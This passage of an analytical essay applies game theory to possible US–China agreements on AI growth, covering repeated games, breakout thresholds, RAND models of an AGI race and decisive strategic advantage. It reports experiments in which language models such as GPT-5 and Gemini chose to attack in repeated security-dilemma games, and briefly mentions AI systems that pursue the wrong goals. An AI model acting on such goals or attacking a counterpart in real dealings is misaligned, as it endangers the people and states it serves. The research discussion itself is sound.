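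Without that assumption, the original problem comes back, which is the regress objection. The declining side would not believe a promise to share the prize, so the rising side offers to stay weak enough that it will have to share. But that offer is also a promise, and the rising side will have the same reason to break it. The two governments could sign a second agreement on inspections and penalties, but they would have to enforce that one too. A deal that preserves the balance of forces removes the cause of preventive war only while the balance holds, and only the two sides that could not trust each other to begin with can maintain it.

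The objection is decisive against a deal that rests on signatures alone, but weaker against one that physically removes capabilities. A government can stop paying its rival an agreed share of revenue in an afternoon, but it needs time to replace scrapped warships or a dismantled data centre, and it may not be able to hide the work. The rival can respond while the rebuilding is under way. The promise to stay weak therefore needs to be enforced mainly against what a government could rebuild, or build secretly, before anyone noticed.

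Repeated dealings are meant to cover that remaining gap by removing the need to trust a single promise to stay in balance for ever. Each power has to believe only that the other will probably comply until the next inspection, because a breach would bring a response that harms the violator more than the breach helps it.

The size of the breach determines whether that can work. In the steady balance described earlier, one side would win a war with probability 0.4. If that side cheats its way to 0.45 before the other finds out, war is worth 4.4 units to the injured side, while peace could still be worth up to 6.4. The injured side therefore has plenty of reason to restore the balance with the small, measured retaliation that Forethought proposes, and no reason to go to war over the violation. If the cheating side reaches 0.9 instead, war is worth only 0.8 units to the injured side and peace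 at most 2.8, so the injured side will probably have to accept whatever terms it can get.

Repeated dealings still require enforcement, but they may keep each breach small enough for the parties to respond to it without outside help. "How repetition makes a deal enforce itself" explains how strong the response must be and how much the parties must value the future.

However, the threat to respond is also a kind of promise, and the injured side may not want to carry it out. Fearon notes the same problem in preventive war. If the declining state could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would not need to fight now. It cannot commit to this because next year it will prefer a poor peace to a war with poor odds. A threat to match a rival's extra data centres is much more credible, since a government may well want to build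 more anyway.

In some situations, repetition also does not help at all. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The number of years they expect to spend in the same town makes no difference, because whoever is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, thinks commitment problems of this general kind add significantly to the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

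## How repetition makes a deal enforce itself

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For two great powers that have agreed to grow in step, cooperating means keeping to the agreed pace and defecting means exceeding it. Suppose a power gets 5 if it defects alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone.

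In a single round, each power does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a power that cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one that defects. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

If the game goes on without end, each power can make its later choices depend on what the other has done. The harshest way to do this is grim trigger, a rule under which a power cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let w be the weight a power puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 in that round is worth w today. A power that keeps cooperating gets 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. A power that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

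3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that weight, cheating gains 2 today and costs 2 in every later round, and those losses are together worth exactly 2 today. At a weight of 0.9 they are worth 18.

The patience needed to sustain a deal therefore depends on the temptation to cheat and on the deal's terms. If cheating while the other power complied yielded 10 instead of 5, the weight would have to be at least 0.78, and if it yielded 100, at least 0.98. Suppose cheating still yields 5, but an uneven deal gives one power 4 a round and the other 2. The favoured power will comply at any weight above 0.25, while the other needs a weight above 0.75. A balance tilted towards Washington would thus make compliance harder to sustain for Beijing than for Washington.

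A power that threatens to answer defection with defection loses nothing more by carrying out the threat, because defecting is the best reply to a power that defects. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with the general result. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any arrangement that is better for all of them than some equilibrium of the game played once, by returning to that equilibrium after a violation.

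*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that players who ignore the past can sustain only mutual defection in this game, but that a single bit of memory is enough to support cooperation. A new government that disregarded how the other side had treated its predecessor would be acting without that memory.

### Many possible outcomes

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, is much broader than Friedman's result. It holds that players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on it. In the game above, a power that always defects gets at least 1 a round, so 1 is the worst its rival can force on it. Possible equilibria therefore include 3 each and a pattern in which one power averages 4.2 and the other 1.1.

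The theorem predicts very little because it allows so many outcomes. It shows that a self-enforcing deal can exist but gives no reason to expect one, and permanent racing is also an equilibrium. Inspections do not remove this problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pay to monitor each other's restraint on AI, and finds that both pushing ahead remains an equilibrium even after both have accepted the monitoring.

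Repetition can turn a game in which cheating is always the better choice into one in which cheating is better only if the other side is likely to cheat. Game theorists call the second game a stag hunt. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two hunters can catch a stag worth 4 to each if they work together, while either hunter alone can catch a hare worth 3. A hunter should go after the stag only if the partner is at least 75 percent likely to do the same.

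The same calculation shows how much trust a deal needs at the start. Suppose each power either follows grim trigger or defects from the first round on. With a weight of 0.6, complying brings 1 more than cheating if the other side complies and 1 less if it cheats, so each power must believe the other is at least 50 percent likely to comply. With a weight of 0.9, complying brings 16 more if the other side complies and 1 less if it cheats, so a 6 percent chance is enough. At exactly 0.5, each power would have to be certain that the other will comply. A deal that barely passes the test for deterrence can therefore fail because neither government trusts the other enough to begin. Talks and confidence-building measures could make the most difference in such cases.

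### A known last round

Cooperation can unravel if both powers know when the game will end. Suppose they know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. Since both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and to every round before it.

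People often don't behave this way. Fudenberg and Maskin note that anecdotes and experiments suggest cooperation is likely when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might reciprocate even at a loss, and so has a reason to protect its own reputation. But they also show that even a tiny suspicion of the right kind of irrationality can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, so this explanation accounts for cooperation without making it much easier to predict.

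Unravelling also depends on the last round having only one equilibrium. If racing is so dangerous that each power would hold back in a single round as long as the other did, the last round has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Each power can then threaten to race in the last round if the other cheats earlier.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests giving resource-sharing deals an expiry date to make them more modest. A fixed date creates a last round unless both sides expect to renew. The two powers could instead let the deal run until one of them gives notice, but the notice period would then lead to a known last round.

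### Growth and the chance that the game ends

The weight on the next round depends on more than a government's patience. If the stakes grow by a fraction g each round and the game ends after any round with probability q, then

w = discount factor × (1 + g) × (1 − q)

Growth raises the weight because a power that cheats now puts a larger prize at risk later. A likely ending lowers it because there may be no later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the results are as follows:

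| Growth per round | Chance the game ends each round | Weight on the next round | Does permanent retaliation deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0% | 50% | 0.45 | No |
| 30% | 50% | 0.585 | Yes |
| 30% | 60% | 0.468 | No |

Without growth, the deal holds as long as the chance that the dealings end in any given round is at most 44 percent. Growth of 30 percent raises that limit to 57 percent.

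These figures assume that all the payoffs grow at the same rate and that an ending stops them regardless of who has cheated. If cheating makes an ending in the cheater's favour more likely, the formula overstates how well repetition enforces the deal, as "What a decisive advantage is and why it ends the game" explains. Fast growth may also make an ending more likely. If the stakes doubled every round but the chance of ending rose to 80 percent, the weight would be only 0.36.

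The length of a round matters at least as much. A weight of 0.45 a year is too low to sustain the deal if the injured side takes a year to respond. If it could respond within a month, the same two governments would have a weight of about 0.94 a round, because they discount one month much less than twelve. The cheater would also gain for only one month before the response.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the extreme case of repeated dealings, in which two firms can observe each other and react at every instant. The firms are AI companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits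 for good. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing together no faster than safety does.

If a firm's departure from pacing is visible at once, it cannot profit before its rival responds. The threat to race forever can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as joint racing, provided racing is not so dangerous that the threat stops being credible. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while, however, the cheater builds a lead that its rival can no longer close. With a moderate risk of disaster, pacing then survives only if the delay in detection is short.

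### Why small steps matter

Suppose the two powers agree to share 100 units of growth equally. If all of it arrives in one step, each expects 50, and a power that seizes everything gains another 50. The other side has no later growth to withhold, so the cheater loses nothing.

If the growth arrives in ten steps of 10 units, a power that seizes the whole first step gets 10 units instead of 5. It gains 5 units but forfeits its 5 units in each of the nine remaining steps, 45 in all. If each step is weighted at 0.9 times the one before, those 45 units are worth about 28 today, still more than five times the gain.

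The protection weakens as the steps run out. Cheating at the ninth step gains 5 and forfeits at most 5, and cheating at the tenth forfeits nothing. If the two powers know in advance that there are ten steps, the deal can also unravel as described above. To prevent this, they would have to keep finding new growth to share, or at least not know which step was the last.

They would also have to avoid very uneven steps. If one step brought 55 units and each of the other nine brought 5, a power that seized the large step would gain an extra 27.5 units, while its shares of the other nine would total only 22.5. The largest step therefore limits what the deal can withstand, however small the others are. A treaty could release jointly controlled resources in even steps, but it could not do the same with breakthroughs in AI research, because nobody can schedule them.

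The calculation also assumes that the injured power can deny the cheater all its later shares. This is plausible for an orbital site, a licence or a mineral shipment that needs the other side's consent, but much less so for data centres on the cheater's own territory. If retaliation could only cut the cheater's share of each later step from 5 to 3, cheating at the first step would forfeit 18 units instead of 45. That would still deter cheating, but with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 40 percent chance that the deal ends before each next step, the 18 units would be worth only about 2.3 today, less than half of what cheating gains. A deal in small steps therefore works better if each power depends on the other for part of its growth.

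### Retaliation a government would carry out

Permanent retaliation deters well in theory but makes poor policy. After a single breach, both powers would get 1 per round forever instead of 3, so both would soon want to cooperate again. If a power expects the other to relent, the threat deters it less.

A shorter punishment can be enough. Fudenberg and Maskin describe strategies in which players punish a violator just long enough to cancel its gain, then return to cooperation. In the game above, a cheater gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. At a weight of 0.9, two rounds of punishment are enough because the cheater loses about 3.4 in today's terms. At 0.585, it takes three rounds. At 0.5, only permanent retaliation is enough, so governments that value the future more can use shorter punishments.

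Another rule is tit for tat, under which each side copies the other's last move. It is proportionate and easy to understand, but a mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. If Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing has cheated and defects for one round, Beijing defects in the next, Washington defects in the round after that, and so on. Each side's payoff then alternates between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 that both get from mutual cooperation.

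The powers could stop the echo by agreeing how a violator returns to compliance. Suppose the violator must cooperate for one round while the injured side defects, after which both cooperate again. The violator gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 twice, so this deters any power that gives the next round a weight of at least two-thirds. This requirement is stricter than 0.5, but the quarrel lasts only one round. The injured side gets 5 in that round, so it has good reason to carry out the punishment.

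In the example of the two powers that agreed to grow by 20 percent a year, one grew by 26. To restore the ratio, the violator would have to hold its growth to about 14 percent the next year while the other kept to 20. That would remove the violator's lead, but it would already have benefited from that lead for a year. The penalty would have to be larger to deter another violation, and larger still if inspectors are likely to miss some violations (see "Detecting a violation in time to answer it").

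False alarms make moderate punishment more valuable. If there is a 5 percent chance each round that one side wrongly sees a breach, a deal enforced by permanent retaliation lasts 20 rounds on average. If each alarm instead leads to two rounds of punishment, the two powers still cooperate about 91 percent of the time. It also helps if an alarm indicates who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed that patient players can sustain cooperation even when they see only noisy signs of each other's actions. Its main condition is that a violation by one player leaves a different statistical pattern from a violation by another. An unexplained rise in worldwide chip sales would not meet this condition, because it would suggest that somebody was cheating without showing who.

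A rival may not believe a threat of retaliation that would badly hurt the punisher. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes this objection to the idea that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Matching a rival's extra growth or withholding a shipment hurts the punisher far less.

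In theory, any punisher who fails to punish can be punished in turn. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a chain of such threats, each enforcing the one before. Two governments could hardly write this chain into a treaty, so in practice they would need responses that the injured side would want to make anyway.

Matching a rival's growth fails this test if racing is so dangerous that even a betrayed power might prefer to slow down. This matters less in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because when the danger is that high, each firm does best to pace as long as the other does, and the firms need no threat.

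### Two RAND models of the race to AGI

The simple game leaves out the arrival of AGI, the event that would matter most to the two powers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, includes it. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the danger of catastrophe.

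In a single round, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. The coordination game has an equilibrium in which both keep to the baseline and another in which both accelerate.

The authors then let the countries play repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not, and the countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress. This return is C each if both keep to the baseline and D each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F. When the countries must choose one pace and stick to it, both keep to the baseline if

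((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

If the benefit of being first outweighs the harm from the danger, the left side is positive. Cooperation then requires the careful pace to bring greater benefits than the reckless one even before AGI arrives. A country that expects acceleration to bring quick commercial or military gains as well as a better chance at AGI will not cooperate, whatever the value of p.

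Grim trigger makes cooperation possible in more cases. The condition the authors derive for it can be rearranged as

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side contains the lasting harms of cheating, which are the added danger and the lost returns from cooperation. The right side contains the cheater's gain in the round before its rival reacts. As p approaches 1, the returns from cooperation outweigh everything else, so the countries can cooperate as long as C is greater than D.

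Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, x is 0.3, the loss from the danger is 10, and the interim returns are the familiar 5, 3 and 1. The countries can then cooperate if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 61 percent. If being first is worth 1,000 instead, the chance must be below about 11 percent. Two governments that both expect a huge prize soon are therefore the least likely to keep such a deal, even if they complied for years while the prize seemed distant.

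Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in their model. They treat the two countries as identical and perfectly informed, and they keep the chance of AGI constant, although it would probably rise as research accumulates. A rising chance makes cooperation harder with every round. The loser in their model still receives B, which may be too much if the winner can dictate terms. In every version of the game, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to do so, which is why the authors stress verification.

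In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. Root starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

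Repetition can do harm when each round may also be the last in which a country can defend itself. If a rival has a 10 percent chance in each round of obtaining a weapon that settles the contest, the chance over ten rounds is 65 percent. A government that expects many such rounds has a strong reason to sabotage its rival early. This is consistent with the folk theorem, which shows only that sufficiently patient players can cooperate if they can punish cheating later. Repetition therefore helps only while countries cannot obtain such weapons.

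Root does find conditions for cooperation after adding cumulative dangers to both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Greater danger also favours cooperation in the other two models. In Abraham and colleagues' condition, a higher cost c makes cooperation easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that face a low risk of disaster cannot keep pacing, while at a moderate risk both racing and pacing are equilibria. At a high risk, unrestricted racing stops being an equilibrium. Faster progress on safety also favours restraint, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace then gives up less growth. A deal between Washington and Beijing would therefore be sturdier if both governments took the shared dangers seriously, but they may find it as hard to agree on the size of those dangers as on the shares.

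### Language models in a repeated game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested similar ideas on AI language models. The models played a repeated security dilemma, a situation in which each side's fear of attack gives it a reason to attack. In each round, each player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

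Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four sets of rules, using four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet, and Google's Gemini. No game lasted more than ten rounds, but in most versions the players did not know about this limit.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, ten rounds known in advance | 100% |
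| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

The known ending had the effect the unravelling argument predicts. In 60 of the 80 games with a known length, the attack came in the first round. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player version, but all 20 of its games with a known length ended in an attack. However, the textbook argument was probably in the models' training data, and Gemini explicitly worked backwards from round ten, so the result may be better evidence that models can apply game theory than of how a government would behave.

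Attacks became less common when players could exchange messages, even though they could not bind themselves and lying carried no penalty, which fits the earlier point about trust. In some games GPT-5 proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. With messages, 27 of the 34 attacks were one-sided, compared with 25 of 52 without them, so talking did more to prevent both players from attacking out of fear than to stop one player who was determined to betray the other.

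The experiment did not test retaliation, because the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. It therefore resembles Fearon's duel between gunslingers more than a deal based on balanced growth. Chupilkin also warns against treating the models as stand-ins for states. The models differed greatly, too. Across all versions of the experiment, 96.3 percent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5 percent of Sonnet's.

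Language models behaved very differently in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game lasted 15 rounds, but the players did not know its length, and a defection did not end it. Average cooperation rates stayed between 89 and 95 percent through the last round. Because these players could also exchange messages, the fairest comparison is with the version of Chupilkin's game in which 42.5 percent of games ended in an attack. The chance to answer a betrayal in the next round is only one possible reason for the higher cooperation, because the experiments differed in other ways, including how they described the choices. For example, "attack" may suggest a war that "defect" does not.

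## What a decisive advantage is and why it ends the game

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes a definition in which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it.

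World domination is hard to recognise in advance, so Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower test. A state passes if it can single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if it might plausibly decide to do so. The test includes willingness because a weapon that one actor would use may be useless to another. For example, a terrorist group might release a disease that kills 99 percent of humanity, but a democratic government would not.

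For an agreement between rivals, it is safer to define a decisive advantage by capability alone, not by the will to use it. Beijing cannot know who will govern the United States in ten years, and Washington knows little more about China's future leaders, so each has to plan for what the other could do.

A repeated deal depends above all on whether anyone could still punish whoever holds the advantage. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes the same problem in civil wars. Factions that agree to share power may be unable to rely on tit for tat, because one that seizes the state in a single defection can eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently.

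### Leads that are not decisive

A technical lead can be very large without being decisive. According to Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies around 10 percent. But the United States cannot make China stop developing AI, and China can still retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

Hegemony, in which one state is much stronger than the others and sets many of their rules, also falls short of a decisive advantage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon uses the example of North Korea. It has 7 percent of America's population, a comparatively tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, yet the United States can neither safely overthrow the Kim regime nor make it give up its weapons programme.

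Two rivals can both have a first-strike advantage at once, but only one can have a decisive advantage over the other. A state that destroys nine-tenths of its rival's missiles does not have a decisive advantage if the rival can still destroy its cities with the rest. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the dominant power may also have to be safe from future attacks. It also notes that the advantage depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

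### The American nuclear monopoly

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials often compare the arrival of superintelligence with the American nuclear monopoly. From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In principle, it could have threatened to destroy Soviet cities unless Moscow abandoned its own bomb project.

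Pimpale reports that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but that the idea never got past a strategy exercise. The mathematician John von Neumann, who became a consultant to RAND in 1948, also supported preventive war because he was confident that Soviet spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it.

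There is good reason to doubt that the atomic monopoly was decisive, because the Soviet Union might still have been able to punish an attack. It had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still won the war. It might have survived the first atomic bombs as well and responded by overrunning western Europe.

Washington also tried to reach an agreement while it was ahead. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946, including the American Baruch Plan. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the effort collapsed when Stalin recognised that the Soviet bloc would be in a permanent minority on the Security Council, which would have secured American dominance for a generation. The Soviet Union, as the weaker side, did not want a deal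 that the United States would in effect enforce.

Nobody tested whether an ultimatum would have worked, so the question remains open. Two governments would find it even harder to agree in real time on whether a new AI capability was decisive.

### The breakout threshold

Suppose two powers divide a flow of resources equally, so that each gets half of it for ever if both comply. Either can instead attempt a breakout, which wins it the whole flow with probability π. If the attempt fails, the rival retaliates and leaves it with a share f. For a government that values every unit equally, complying pays only if

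½ > π + (1 − π)f

which rearranges to

π < (½ − f)/(1 − f)

The discount factor does not appear because a more patient government places more value on both the half share it would keep by complying and the whole flow it might win by breaking out, in the same proportion. Patience helped in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the cheater gained once and lost in every later round, whereas a government that breaks out successfully keeps gaining in every later round.

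A government with 5,000 of 10,000 units is much more reluctant to gamble if it has the logarithmic values from "What each side gains from a deal". The table compares the two cases. In the first row, failure leaves the government with logarithmic values one unit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

| Share left after a failed breakout | Complying pays below this chance of success, linear values | The same, logarithmic values |
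|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 44% | 70% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 17% | 24% |

The last row shows a problem for a deal that relies on small, proportionate punishments. If a government loses only a fifth of its share after a failed breakout, falling from 50 percent to 40, a one-in-four chance of success is enough to tempt even the risk-averse government. The two powers would therefore need to punish an attempted breakout much more harshly than a few points of excess growth. They would also have to tell the two apart, which is hard because a breakout may begin as excess growth.

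Harsher punishment for failure raises the linear threshold, but it cannot deter a government that is certain of success, because that government expects never to be punished. If failure meant a nuclear war that a government considered as bad as winning everything would be good, f would be −1 and the threshold would rise to 75 percent.

Risk aversion helps sustain the deal much more than patience does. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that many of the restraints on human governments, including this reluctance to gamble, would not apply to an artificial system. In the first row of the table, handing the decision to an AI system that valued every unit equally would lower the threshold from 92.5 to 50 percent.

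Patience can even make a breakout more attractive if the attempt requires an initial sacrifice, because a patient government gives more weight to what it could win later. Suppose a power has to give up its whole half share for a year while it prepares, and then wins everything or loses everything. With linear values, complying is better only if π, the probability of winning, is below 1/(2δ), where δ is the discount factor. The threshold is 71 percent for a government with a discount factor of 0.7, 56 percent at 0.9 and 50.5 percent at 0.99.

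The chance of success must also stay below the threshold every year, and a patient government might comply now only because it expects better odds later.

### When a longer view makes conflict likelier

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explain how two well-informed rivals can choose war because they care about the future. In the short run, both do better by settling. But if gains against a rival today help a state make further gains later, the rewards of winning compound, and each side gives up its chance of a permanent advantage by settling.

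In an invented example, two countries together produce 100 units a year. In peace, each gets 50 and spends 15 on arms, which leaves 35. If they fight this year, they have already bought the arms, the war destroys 60 units, and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 40. From next year on, the winner gets all 100 units and needs no arms.

On average, war leaves each country with 5 units this year instead of 35, a loss of 30, but with 50 instead of 35 in every later year, a gain of 15 a year. At a discount factor of 0.6, the later gains are worth 22.5 units today, so the countries keep the peace. At 0.9 they are worth 135, so both countries prefer war. They prefer war whenever the discount factor is above two-thirds. As in Powell's finding about the cost of deterrence, war is tempting because it ends the expense of the rivalry, so cheaper deterrence would make it less tempting. Risk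 aversion would also make it less tempting.

McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, extend the argument to a model with no last period. The adversaries in this model cannot enforce long-term contracts about arms, and under some conditions even short-term agreements break down as each side tries to gain a better position for the future. Tingley likewise finds that when bargaining strength is about to shift, war becomes more likely as the chance of further dealings rises.

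*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) provides some experimental support for the theory. In its laboratory test, open conflict became more likely as the future became more important, as predicted. The participants were playing for small sums and faced nothing like a government's risks, so the result is better evidence for the theory's logic than for how often states will fight.

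A longer view helps make a deal enforceable, but it can also prevent states from signing one. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt and then enforce it through repeated dealings. Each prefers a different agreement and can hold out until the other gives in. If both expect the agreement to last, better terms are worth more to each, and patient states mind the delay less, so both have more reason to hold out and a deal is harder to reach.

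Fearon gives an example in which a state loses five times the yearly difference between the better and the worse terms for each year without a deal. If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, the two states reach agreement within a year 63 percent of the time. By the same formula, the figure falls to 39 percent if they discount by 5 percent and to 18 percent if they discount by 2 percent. These are the worst cases, since the model also has equilibria with shorter delays. Fearon adds that the theory yields no clear result when states can offer compromises between the two agreements, as the United States and China could.

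Early Cold War diplomacy fits the model quite well. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was expensive but expected Moscow to give way first. An American government that expects its lead in AI computing to grow could reason the same way and keep putting off a deal.

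Giving the agreement an expiry date would reduce this problem because the exact terms would matter for less time, but it would create the known last round described earlier.

### How AI might confer such an advantage

Forethought considers how the leading country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones, until the largest produced over 99 percent of the world's output.

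Trade makes this harder because the other countries could form a bloc, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories abroad, which would then build the new machines themselves. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects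 leaks to stop once AI systems do the research, because spies could no longer recruit a human who knows the secrets. The commenter thinks a head start of years, or perhaps months, would then be enough unless other countries attacked or imposed a very strong embargo.

Repeated enforcement works better against this route than against a sudden attack, since a rival that sees the gap widening has time to respond. Nuclear weapons, though, may be less useful against it. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country could take nearly all future resources by claiming those in space, without touching its rival's territory. In the 2025 chapter, Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and where the balance of interests matters at least as much as conventional strength. A government might well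 risk nuclear war to save its capital, but it would have trouble convincing anyone that it would do so for a share of the Sun's energy. So a power could keep its independence and still lose nearly everything the deal had promised it.

Weapons offer a faster route to a decisive advantage. Pimpale expects the first usable weapon to be one people can already foresee, such as drone swarms or cyberweapons, because early superintelligence would develop easier technologies first and its owner would have reason not to wait for better ones. The owner could openly threaten rivals with some of these weapons, but others would work only while secret, so the owner could not bargain with them and the victim would get no warning.

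To be decisive against a nuclear power, a weapon would also have to prevent or blunt nuclear retaliation ("What must be balanced as both sides grow" covers how many weapons must survive an attack). Shulman (2011) argues that such a weapon is much more plausible if progress is fast. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and delays of a few years put the later powers one or two generations of weapons behind. During an intelligence explosion, a delay of only months might put a rival many technological generations behind. Shulman thinks a lead that large is much more likely than any single-generation lead to let the leader disarm its nuclear rivals safely.

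### Whether anybody would win

Fearon thinks AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no test data and the defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random.

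Fearon thinks perfect missile defence seems no easier to achieve. A state that doubted its missiles would get through could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, the way traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near that country's ports. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

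Anyone can answer each of these points by imagining a more powerful AI, for example one that controls the minds of enemy officers. Fearon replies that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it, and racing to build it makes little sense because nobody could safely trust their own government with it. This is a fair complaint about the debate, but it is less effective against Shulman, whose argument needs only a long technological lead. Fearon also accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapted, so much depends on whether a defender could adapt faster than an attacker could build.

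The attacker would be slow too. Pimpale notes that a new weapon may need a lot of power and long physical experiments, and may not work properly when first used. Fearon adds that governments would still have to build factories and reorganise armies, which involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Pimpale also expects systems like today's to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects might advance together without any gaining a massive lead.

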